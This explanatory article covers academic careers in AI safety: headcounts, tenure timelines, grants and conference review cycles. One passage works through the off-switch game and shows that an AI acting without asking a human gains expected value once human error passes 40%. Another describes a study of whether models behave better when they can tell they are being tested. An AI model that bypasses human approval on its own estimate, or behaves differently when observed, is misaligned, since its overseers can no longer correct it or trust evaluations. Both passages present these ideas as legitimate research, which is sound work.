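# Why academic careers in AI safety are slow and how universities compete with frontier laboratories for researchers

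## Who employs AI safety researchers

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its designers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile inputs) and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers. The people who do this work are employed by universities, nonprofits, a few government institutes and frontier laboratories, which are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All of these employers recruit from much the same pool. Universities are at a disadvantage because a permanent academic post takes more than a decade to reach, while frontier laboratories pay far more and have most of the computing power.

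Counts of AI safety researchers can differ severalfold depending on how the field is defined. Some people count only work on preventing catastrophe or human extinction, while others include work on harms such as chatbots damaging users' mental health. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who leads a safety panel at OpenAI, takes the broader view. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), he said the panel deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues".

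### What the work consists of

Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to know whether a language model internally represents that a statement is false. She feeds it several thousand true and false sentences and records the activations, the numbers that the model's inner layers produce. Then she trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. Even 95% accuracy is weak evidence, because the probe may only be detecting the word "not". So she tests it on sentences of a different form, then alters the activations along the direction the probe found to see whether the model's answers change. She spends much of the week finding out why the effect disappeared in a larger model.

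An evaluator might build a practice computer network with a known security hole, give a model some tools and a goal, and run it fifty times. Reading the logs takes longer than computing the score. A run may fail because the model lacks the skill, a tool was broken, or the model refused, and it may succeed because somebody left the password in a file. If the model succeeds in 10 of 50 runs, its success rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 33%, so another model that scores 30% is not clearly more dangerous.

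Theorists can do most of their work on paper. One example is the off-switch game, which a group at Berkeley introduced in 2016. A machine is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know. It can act, which is worth E[U] on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the human decide. A human who knows U and chooses well will permit the action only when U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. If U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6. The theorist then examines the assumption the result depends on, here that the human chooses well. If the human decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, so acting without asking has the higher expected value once the error rate passes 40%.

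### The four kinds of employer

Any of these projects could happen at any of the four kinds of employer, but the money and the control over the results differ a good deal. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual contracts vary.

| Employer | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | Who owns the results | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | The university pays professors; government and philanthropic grants pay for most students and equipment | The professor, within what funders will support | Usually the university for inventions; authors for their papers | The authors |
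| Frontier laboratory | The company, from investment and sales | Management, with some freedom for senior researchers | The company | The company, after internal review |
| Nonprofit | Philanthropic donors, sometimes contracts | The director and senior staff, with an eye to donors | The nonprofit, which often releases them freely | The nonprofit, apart from material it holds in confidence |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Officials, under ministers' priorities | The state | The institute, within security and confidentiality rules |

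Managers at a company control its research agenda, most visibly when they reorganise its teams. In 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The change is defensible, since warnings from a central risk team can go unread, and The Next Web pointed out that many security organisations have made the same change and called it an improvement. Still, managers chose the new structure for the researchers. A university head of department has no comparable power over what a professor studies, although a funder can decline to renew the grant.

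The companies' priorities also shape what they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety or reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. This is roughly what one would expect from companies with products to release, but access may also explain part of it, since their staff can study a model before outsiders can.

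Nonprofits and government institutes are less tied to commercial products, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and the terms of access can limit what they publish. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the UK's AI Security Institute both work under these conditions.

Some people fit in two rows. Kolter teaches at Carnegie Mellon and leads a four-person panel that, as Fortune reported, has the authority to stop OpenAI from releasing a system the panel finds unsafe. Small companies such as Goodfire, which does interpretability research, fit none of the rows well because they are businesses but don't train frontier models.

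A PhD student is a trainee researcher who works under a professor for several years, usually on a modest stipend, and writes a thesis. A postdoc has a PhD and holds a temporary research job, usually in someone else's group. An assistant professor is the most junior kind of professor in the American system but works independently. She picks her own topics, raises her own grants, teaches, and supervises students. Her post is usually on the tenure track, which means that after a fixed trial period the university either makes it permanent or dismisses her. A tenured professor has a permanent post and is very hard to dismiss. Students do much of the hands-on research in a university group, and one professor on a panel recorded at MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, told the audience to talk to his students if they wanted the real story.

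### How many there are

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every figure is an estimate. Estimates for OpenAI alone vary widely. In Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that about 30 people there worked on "AGI safety" before a run of resignations, and about 16 by August 2024. He meant research on preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) reported that Kolter gave a figure of about 200 in 2026, during the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. His figure included teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, write the specification of how models should behave, and conduct investigations. OpenAI grew between the two dates, but the broader definition probably accounts for most of the difference.

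The best count across several companies comes from a Bloomberg column, Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). The laboratories declined to give Olson figures, so the column uses a count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. The firm found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, has the details.

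The Glass.ai figure could be too high or too low. Counting temporary fellows and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) inflates it, but the firm could easily have missed researchers with generic job titles and sparse LinkedIn pages. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, and Anthropic objected that all its key teams work on safety. That may well be true, but it would be easier to accept if the companies had provided their own figures, which Mint reported they again declined to do.

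Estimates of the field's size usually come from listing the organisations known for safety work and estimating the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and recent output. A 2025 estimate covering about 70 organisations put the total at about 600 full-time technical researchers and roughly 500 more people in policy, governance and advocacy. Of the technical researchers, about 130 were in university groups, 90 in frontier laboratories, 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute and 330 in nonprofits and small companies.

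That split is much less certain than the total. It is based on counts of 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which cover only teams with an explicit safety agenda. Replacing those 85 people with Glass.ai's count of 373 raises the total to nearly 900 and the frontier laboratories' share from about 15% to over 40%. This is weak evidence because the two counts use different definitions and dates, but it is enough to show that nobody can say with confidence whether companies or nonprofits employ more safety researchers.

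Older figures are lower, and they often measure something different. Writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) gave a figure of about 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* He counted full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one, and included only people working directly to prevent an AI-related existential catastrophe. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a later 80,000 Hours passage that puts "a few thousand people" on the most important risks from AGI. Some of that rise is real growth, but some must come from the wording, since "the most important risks" covers more than existential catastrophe.

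These lists undercount university researchers the most. A list of safety organisations will include a professor whose group has "alignment" or "safety" in its name but omit a colleague who has worked on adversarial attacks for ten years and calls it machine learning. Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard, another member of the panel at MIT CSAIL, said that everyone on the panel worked on AI safety in some capacity, and that she had started almost a decade earlier, through interpretability. Even groups that do carry the label can be undercounted. The 2025 tally has 10 people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the centre put its technical staff at about 18.

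Counting papers avoids the problem of labels, but it does not show how many people work on safety. Two of the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, and a language model that read the titles and abstracts classed 999 of them, about 8%, as AI safety. Of the 954 with full text available, only about 150 had a verifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. University departments are the most likely source of the other 800 or so, but the data do not settle this. Having a language model classify abstracts is also a crude test, and many of the researchers it counts probably write mostly about other topics.

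The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses an even broader definition. It trained a model to find articles related to safety or security, and warns that the model produces false positives. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, seven of the ten organisations with the most articles are universities. Carnegie Mellon ranks first with 646 and Tsinghua University in Beijing second with 588. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten leading companies, but Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, is, with 93 articles. This does not mean that Bosch does more than Anthropic to prevent an AI catastrophe, because article counts under a broad definition favour employers whose staff publish a lot, especially universities.

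A reasonable starting estimate for 2026 is that about 900 people do full-time technical work in organisations that call it safety. This is probably low because it leaves out many academics. Including everyone at universities who works on the same problems under another name would plausibly bring the total into the thousands. No published count supports a more exact figure.

### The move from universities to companies

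Companies have not always employed so many AI researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two GPUs, the type of chip on which most AI models now run. The next year Hinton sold a startup that grew out of his university laboratory to Google, and all three went to work there. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) treats the sale as an early signal of a wider reorganisation. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI and jointly led its "superalignment" team, which researched AI safety.

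Akcigit and colleagues linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers, not only those in safety. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The increase was steady and began well before Hinton's departure. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including nonprofits and government bodies. People enter the data only once they have published a paper, so company engineers who never publish are not counted.

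Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the centre of AI research has shifted decisively to private laboratories. As a symbol of this shift, they cite the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for work done inside the company. They are right about headcount and computing power, but publication has shifted much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over the period in which its share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points.

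## How long it takes to become a tenured professor

The path to a permanent university post has five stages: admission to a PhD, the PhD, often a postdoc, a search for a faculty job, and the tenure clock, which is the number of years an assistant professor has before the tenure decision. In the United States, the five stages usually take 11 to 14 years in total. The national surveys don't separate AI safety researchers from other computer scientists, so most of the durations below describe computer science as a whole.

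### From application to doctorate

Most American computer science departments admit PhD students once a year. Applications close around December, offers go out from February, students reply by mid-April, and the programme begins in August or September. Students therefore start about nine months after applying, and a candidate who misses the deadline waits another year.

Many applicants to computing PhD programs get no offer. In *Doctoral Programs*, the PhD chapter of the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, departments in the United States and Canada reported about 47,000 applications and 6,000 offers, or one offer for every eight applications. Individual odds are better than that because most people apply to several departments, but they are probably getting worse. Among departments that reported every year, applications from abroad rose 88% between 2022 and 2025 and domestic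 applications rose 44%, while the number of new computer science students fell 15% in 2025.

The best figures for the PhD itself come from the US Survey of Earned Doctorates, a census of new research doctorates run by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Its 2024 edition covered 58,131 people at 459 institutions. According to the center's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, the median computer scientist finished 5.7 years after starting the doctoral programme and 8.0 years after the bachelor's degree, at age 30.4. Master's degrees at other universities and years in ordinary jobs explain most of the difference. These figures exclude people who quit, and the pandemic may have slowed some of the 2024 graduates, who mostly started around 2018.

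British PhDs are shorter, usually three to four years. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by a safety researcher who left a German programme, gives a range of three to seven years depending on the country. Part of the difference arises because American students often enter straight from a bachelor's degree and spend much of their first two years on courses, whereas most continental universities expect a two-year master's degree first. A European who takes two years for the master's and four for the PhD has spent six years, slightly more than the American median. The students who save time are mainly those who enter a British PhD directly from a bachelor's degree or after a one-year master's. Even they may lose some of that time later, because a shorter PhD leaves less time to publish before applying for jobs.

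### From doctorate to tenure

A postdoc is optional in computer science, but most newcomers to the tenure track now seem to do one. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports where 218 assistant professors who started in 2025 came from. Recent postdocs made up 38%, people from other universities 34%, and new PhDs 17%. Many of those from other universities presumably held faculty posts already. Excluding everyone in that group, 57% were recent postdocs and about 26% were new PhDs.

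In a survey of PhD alumni in autumn 2020, postdocs in engineering, mathematics and computer science lasted an average of 27.0 months, ten months less than in the life and health sciences (Council of Graduate Schools, 2022). Postdocs in AI could be shorter than this average because companies offer well-paid jobs, or longer because competition for faculty jobs keeps some researchers in postdocs.

Faculty hiring is annual too. The University of South Carolina's *The Department of Philosophy is hiring in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence!* is a typical advertisement. The department began reviewing applications on 20 October 2025 for a post starting on 15 August 2026, ten months later. San Jose State University's *Assistant Professor in Philosophy of Technology*, from the following season, advertises a job starting in August 2027. Computer science departments keep a similar calendar, interviewing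 in late winter and making offers in spring.

A candidate can apply for faculty jobs during the last year of a PhD or postdoc, so the search adds no time if she gets one. If she doesn't, she normally waits a year for the next hiring season. The departments in the Taulbee Survey awarded about 2,200 computing doctorates in 2025 and hired 303 assistant professors, roughly one for every seven doctorates. Most graduates aren't competing for those posts, since 62% of those with a known first job went into industry. The departments tried to fill 388 assistant professorships and left 85 empty. When the Computing Research Association asked why posts of all ranks had gone unfilled, 46% of the answers were that candidates had turned the offer down, and 21% were that the department had found nobody suitable.

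University rules set how long an assistant professor has to earn tenure. The American Association of University Professors recommended in 1940 that this trial period last no more than seven years, and the usual schedule still fits within that limit. An assistant professor applies for tenure at the start of her sixth year, outside experts and senior colleagues review her case, and she has an answer by the summer. If she is denied tenure, she gets a seventh year in which to find another job. Some universities, including Carnegie Mellon and MIT, allow longer. British universities have no tenure in this sense. A new lecturer there is typically on probation for three to five years and then holds an open-ended contract.

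### A student who starts in autumn 2027

Suppose a student applies in December 2026 and begins an American PhD the following autumn. The table assumes five to six years for the PhD, up to two as a postdoc and six more to reach tenure.

| Milestone | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the PhD | 2027 | 2027 |
| Finishes the PhD | 2032 | 2033 |
| Becomes an assistant professor | 2032 | 2035 |
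| Gets tenure | 2038 | 2041 |

The late end of this range is closer to the normal case than it looks. A student who takes the median 5.7 years to finish her doctorate, does an average postdoc of 27 months and then waits six years for tenure gets it in the second half of 2041, or in 2039 if she skips the postdoc. If she receives her doctorate at the median age, she has tenure at 36 without a postdoc and at 38 or 39 with one. These figures assume that every stage works out the first time. A failed hiring season adds a year, and so does the extension of the tenure clock that many universities grant for the birth of a child.

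An aspiring professor can shorten the PhD and the postdoc more than any other stage. A student who arrives with a master's degree and a couple of publications may finish the PhD in four years, and one with an outstanding record can skip the postdoc and go directly to a faculty job. Choosing a British PhD can save a year or two. Applicants can't change the admission and hiring calendars, so they can only make sure to start on time.

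Many universities will consider a tenure case early or give credit for years as an assistant professor elsewhere, but applying early is risky if the department allows only one attempt. Researchers can also build a reputation at a company and return directly to a senior academic post, though this is uncommon. The Computing Research Association counted 55 hires from industry in 2025 across all types of academic jobs, and most were outside the tenure track.

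### How much AI changes during one PhD

A student who began a PhD on AI safety in autumn 2021 was early in her second year when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following March. At the median pace, she will finish in mid-2027.

METR has a measure of AI capability that covers most of this period. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It also runs the AI agent six times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and finds the length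 at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, a curve of this kind on a logarithmic time scale can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success and b sets how steeply it falls. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of b. Take b = 1 for illustration and a horizon of one hour. The model then succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and on 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty and has nothing to do with how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

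METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 320 minutes. METR corrected an error in its method in March 2026, which changed the values slightly. In May, when the student who started in 2021 was in her fifth year, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that model's time horizon at at least 16 hours, more than 250 times the GPT-4 figure.

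When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is partly because only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version released in January 2026 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the other 26 lengths. A model that solves nearly everything also leaves few failures to fit the curve to, so the point where success drops to 50% could be almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5, whose 95% interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

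The measure is also narrow, because METR compares the models with somebody new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, working on a self-contained task that a computer can score. Most research is not like that, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace a doctoral student for two days.

Some thesis topics can age quickly. A chapter that measured what language models could do in 2022 is now mostly of historical interest. A student's theory and methods may last longer, because she can rerun a probe designed for a small model on a larger one, and a theorem about when a machine should defer to a human remains true. Students can also change topic, and many do.

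I would put no weight on the same arithmetic for the student who starts in 2027.

If METR's doubling time since 2023, which is 131 days, held for the 11 years to her earliest tenure date, there would be about 30 doublings, a more than billionfold increase. It is hard to say what an increase that large would mean. Whether the pace should put anyone off starting depends on what else they could do with those years and on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability.

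### The first years of a new research group

An assistant professor can write papers from her first week, but building a research group takes her much longer. Suppose the 2027 student takes the fastest route and accepts a faculty job in spring 2032. PhD applications for that autumn closed the previous December, before she had the offer. The first students she recruits herself apply in December 2032 and arrive in autumn 2033, when her second year begins. They then have to take courses and learn the field.

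Her tenure case is due in autumn 2037. By then her first students will have worked with her for four years. At the median pace, none of them will graduate until 2039, a year after the university decides, so the decision depends heavily on work she did herself or with her first one or two students.

A new professor can avoid some of this delay by taking on students who are already in the department, sharing supervision with a colleague, or hiring a postdoc, who can start at any time of year. Some departments also let her postpone her start by a year, and she can use that year to recruit.

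A new professor's research group may also stay small. The Computing Research Association reports that the median programme awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track post. If a doctorate takes 5.7 years, that implies two or three doctoral students per professor, not counting those who quit. Popular AI groups are often much larger, but a new professor with two students loses half her group if one leaves for a company.

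Teaching and grant applications take up much of an assistant professor's time. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) describe assistant professors who must set up a research programme, publish, supervise, teach substantial courses, sit on committees and keep submitting proposals. Each proposal needs a budget, a data plan and often a team of collaborators, and nobody pays for the hours spent on an unsuccessful one. Allen and Taufer are professors writing partly from experience, and they call for surveys to test how common these problems are, though the list of duties is hardly controversial.

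### Government grants and the federal cuts

A university usually gives a new professor start-up money for the first few years. After that she needs grants, and for American computer scientists the most important source is the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF has long aimed to tell most applicants within six months whether it will fund them, and the paperwork for an award takes about another month. A professor who applies in September can expect the money around April if all goes well, which is too late to recruit students for that autumn. She can immediately use the grant to pay a current student, but a student she recruits with it may not arrive until two years after she applied.

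Most grant applications fail, and the odds have worsened. Allen and Taufer report that in the 2025 fiscal year the NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. If a professor submits three proposals and the outcomes are independent, her chance of winning at least one grant drops from about 60% to 47%. Assuming independence probably overstates these chances, since a weak applicant's proposals all tend to be weak.

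The NSF also ran a programme for computing researchers in their first years, the CISE Research Initiation Initiative, which has supported people outside the big research universities. Its latest call is now archived. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. An existing team can meet that deadline far more easily than a professor who arrived the previous August.

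The federal cuts have also affected students. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, says that many universities have paused doctoral admissions entirely and turned away qualified applicants, including in AI. It also describes students who lost their funding partway through, had to find new supervisors or abandon their thesis work, and in some cases finished more than a year late. The association lobbies for its members, so it has an incentive to stress the damage, and its account doesn't show how many computer science students were affected. The 15% fall in new computer science PhD students in 2025 is consistent with its account, but visa problems or caution about future budgets could also explain the fall.

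For the 2026 fiscal year, the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, but Congress kept it close to its previous level. A professor planning a five-year project still has to allow for the chance that the White House could propose another cut.

### Faster money for safety research

Several funders have programmes specifically for AI safety, and some reply much sooner than the NSF. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, announced a call for technical safety research in early 2025 with about $40 million to spend. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks. Those it encouraged then wrote a full proposal, so getting the money took longer. But a professor whose idea was unsuitable could find out before putting a month into a full proposal.

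The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. Seven months from launch to announcement is no faster than the NSF, though successful applicants may have heard earlier. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 safety projects in early 2025, an average of about $370,000 each.

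These three sums total roughly $85 million, spread over several years. Allen and Taufer cite annual research spending of $45.5 million at a single American computing department at the 90th percentile. The safety programmes together would cover that department's research spending for less than two years. But few academics work on AI safety, so the money can make a large difference to an individual professor. A £1 million grant could pay for several postdocs, who can start long before her first PhD students would arrive.

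This money helps professors once they have a job, and it may help postdocs get one, but they still have to apply in the autumn and wait just as long for tenure.

### Where universities are hiring

Universities are creating jobs quickly in some fields, most clearly in the philosophy of AI. In *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, Palmer (2026) counted more than a dozen philosophy departments that had announced searches for tenure-track faculty in AI by mid-October 2026, including those at Purdue and Georgia Tech. Student demand is one reason, and internal politics is another. Joshua Thurow, who chairs the philosophy and classics department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, told Palmer that many departments struggle to get any hire approved, and that "AI is the thing that every university is excited about right now".

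Most AI jobs in philosophy are long-term academic posts rather than short contracts. Daily Nous' *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* found that junior positions have made up more than half of the advertised AI jobs in philosophy since 2015, and that 2016 was the last full year in which fixed-term posts outnumbered tenure-track ones. Only some of these jobs involve AI safety research. A philosopher in one of them may work on alignment, whether machines have minds, or how students should think about chatbots.

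Other universities are hiring across departments. *AI faculty search underway* (WashU, 2026) describes a plan by Washington University in St. Louis to recruit more than 30 professors in three years. The search had drawn over 500 applications by November 2026. Of its four themes, the closest to AI safety is the governance of AI agents. Computing departments, where most technical safety research in universities takes place, have expanded less. In the departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, the number of assistant professors fell 6.6% in 2025, but it was still 20% higher than five years earlier, and departments said they planned to grow again.

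More vacancies improve a candidate's chances of finding a job in her first season, which can save a year or two, but they don't shorten the PhD or the tenure clock. Philosophers have an advantage over computer scientists in that they can do most of their research without a laboratory group, so a philosopher who starts in August can work at full speed as soon as she has prepared her courses.

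## What universities reward and how long papers take

An assistant professor applies for tenure with a file containing her CV, best papers, research plan, grant record and evidence of her teaching. Her department also asks senior researchers at other universities, often ten or so, how much her work has mattered and how she compares with others at her stage. Her tenured colleagues vote on the file, and university committees then review the vote. Criteria vary, but most research universities require only competent teaching from a strong researcher and won't grant tenure for good teaching if the research record is weak.

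In machine learning, conference papers count more than journal articles, and the leading general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A colleague who works on databases may be unable to judge an interpretability paper, but he can see that NeurIPS accepted it and that 300 papers cite it. Outside letters from experts are meant to correct for this, and the Computing Research Association has advised departments to read a candidate's best few papers instead of counting them all. However, *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites earlier studies of academic careers which found that universities and funders still rely heavily on numbers of papers and citations, even where they try to credit other kinds of work.

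The pressure to "publish or perish" comes from counting output against a fixed deadline. An assistant professor has about five years of work to show when her tenure file goes out for review. Suppose she can spend three of them on one large project or on three one-year projects. If a short project has a 25% chance of acceptance each time she submits it, and she submits it at most twice, she publishes it with probability 1 − 0.75², or 44%. Three short projects then give her 1.3 papers on average. The large project gives her one paper at most, so its citations and recommendation letters have to make up the difference.

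Some useful work doesn't count towards tenure. The political scientist Munger points out in *Saving Academics from Themselves* that reading earns no credit, and many academics have told him privately that they barely read because they can't spare the time from writing. He adds that a bad study still helps a tenure case if it goes viral. He writes from experience, mostly in the social sciences, but the incentive is the same in computer science.

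### One safety paper in the 2026 calendar

Suppose a postdoc wants to know whether a leading language model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. She starts on 12 January 2026 with the strongest model she can get. By the end of February she has written 300 pairs of scenarios, each pairing an obvious test with a realistic situation, and has found a gap in behaviour. She spends March running controls, because the realistic scenarios may simply be harder, and repeating the experiment on two other models. In April she writes up the results in nine pages, the limit at NeurIPS.

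She also has to watch her competitors. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, reviewers should not reject her paper for resembling one that appeared online after 1 March. But if another group posts the same finding in February, it counts as earlier work and her result is no longer new.

She submits the paper to NeurIPS on 6 May, and the reviews arrive on 22 July. One reviewer asks whether the effect holds in a model released in June. She can reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters and include new results, but she can't upload a revised paper, and the reviewers base their recommendation on the May version. They finish their discussion on 10 August, and she receives the decision on 24 September. If the paper is accepted, she presents it in December in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris.

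A paper submitted to NeurIPS or ICLR will probably be rejected. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%. The ICLR total includes roughly 5,000 papers that were withdrawn, many presumably after poor reviews. ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that got a decision.

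Acceptance decisions involve a good deal of luck. In 2021 NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A tenure committee that counts acceptances therefore partly rewards luck, although luck matters less over twenty papers than over five.

If NeurIPS rejects the paper, she can submit it to ICLR next, but the deadlines barely allow it. Authors had to register an abstract for ICLR 2027 by 18 September, six days before the NeurIPS decision, and submit the paper by 25 September, one day after it. NeurIPS forbids authors to submit the same work to another archival venue while it is under review, so even a placeholder abstract carries some risk. One day is too short to revise the paper, so she has to start in August, using the NeurIPS reviews, before she knows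 whether NeurIPS will accept it. ICLR will announce its decisions on 16 December. If she misses that round, the ICML deadline is normally in late January and the conference is in July, a year and a half after she began.

The leading model is replaced much faster than this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the median time a model stays in the lead at about seven weeks in 2026. The last column of the table is a rough guide, calculated for her paper as if every model led for exactly seven weeks.

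| Milestone | Date | Weeks since she began | Changes of leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 6 May 2026 | 16 | about 2 |
| Reviews | 22 July | 27 | about 4 |
| NeurIPS decision | 24 September | 36 | about 5 |
| NeurIPS presentation | 8 December | 47 | about 7 |
| ICLR decision, after a rejection | 16 December | 48 | about 7 |

A model remains relevant after a better one overtakes it, because people keep using it and its successors often behave in similar ways. But a reader in December won't learn from this paper whether the best model at that time behaves differently when it is being tested.

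Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likens to three years elsewhere. NeurIPS takes longer, at 20 weeks from submission to decision. ICLR's calendar shortens the wait for a decision from 120 days in the 2026 round to 82 days in the 2027 round.

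### What a preprint fixes

She can post the paper on arXiv, a free online archive, on the day she submits it, so she doesn't have to wait for any of this to share her findings. NeurIPS allows this as long as she doesn't advertise the paper aggressively during review, and ICLR's *A more open process* calls posting papers early "an overwhelmingly common practice" in machine learning. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

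A preprint in May makes the result public 31 weeks before the presentation, so peer review mostly no longer delays the spread of knowledge. The preprint doesn't shorten the 16 weeks she spent on experiments and writing, but a company researcher would need much of that time too.

A paper counts for more in a faculty job application once a conference has accepted it. Suppose a researcher is applying for faculty jobs in autumn 2026. Departments start reading applications between October and December, so a NeurIPS acceptance in late September comes just in time to go on her CV. If NeurIPS rejects the paper and ICLR accepts it in mid-December, many deadlines have already passed, and her application lists the paper as "under review". She can write to the departments with the news, and a professor who knows the area may have read the preprint anyway. But a committee with 300 applications uses accepted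 papers to decide which applications to read closely.

An assistant professor's last useful submission deadline is in the spring before her tenure case is reviewed. Later papers can still help as preprints, which outside letter writers do judge, but colleagues from other fields give unreviewed papers less weight. Publication delays do the most harm to people with few papers. A student with two may miss a hiring season because one is delayed, whereas a professor with thirty can let one wait a year.

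### Which safety work fits the system

NeurIPS reviewers score papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. A new method that beats older ones on a standard benchmark does well on all four with little explanation. For example, a paper can show in one table that its defence cuts the success rate of attacks on a model from 40% to 10%. Even a careful replication of an existing defence scores badly on originality, though the field may need it more than a new method.

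In its *Call For Papers 2026*, NeurIPS asks for new and original research but also encourages in-depth analysis of the limits of existing methods. Authors can now label a paper "Negative Results" or "Concept & Feasibility", the second being for risky ideas with preliminary evidence, and reviewers get separate guidance for each. Both labels carry a warning that the bar is expected to be high, but the "Theory" label does not. NeurIPS also tells area chairs, the senior reviewers who recommend decisions, that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". This is decent evidence of bias against such subjects, since the organisers see the reviews.

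Negative results have other outlets. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal, reviews papers year-round and judges them mainly on whether the evidence supports the claims, and less on how important the claims are. Its papers can also reach a conference audience. According to NeurIPS (2026), the December meeting will include 88 papers from journals, 64 of them from *Transactions*. That is few compared with the thousands of papers in the main track.

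Conceptual work is harder to publish in machine learning. Much early thinking about alignment consisted of arguments about how an advanced system might behave, without an experiment or a theorem. NeurIPS opened a track for position papers in 2025 and accepted 40 of the 496 it fully considered, about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). It was a pilot year and the papers covered all of machine learning, so the rate is weak evidence about safety arguments in particular. A philosopher can publish the same argument in a philosophy journal, where her department will count it.

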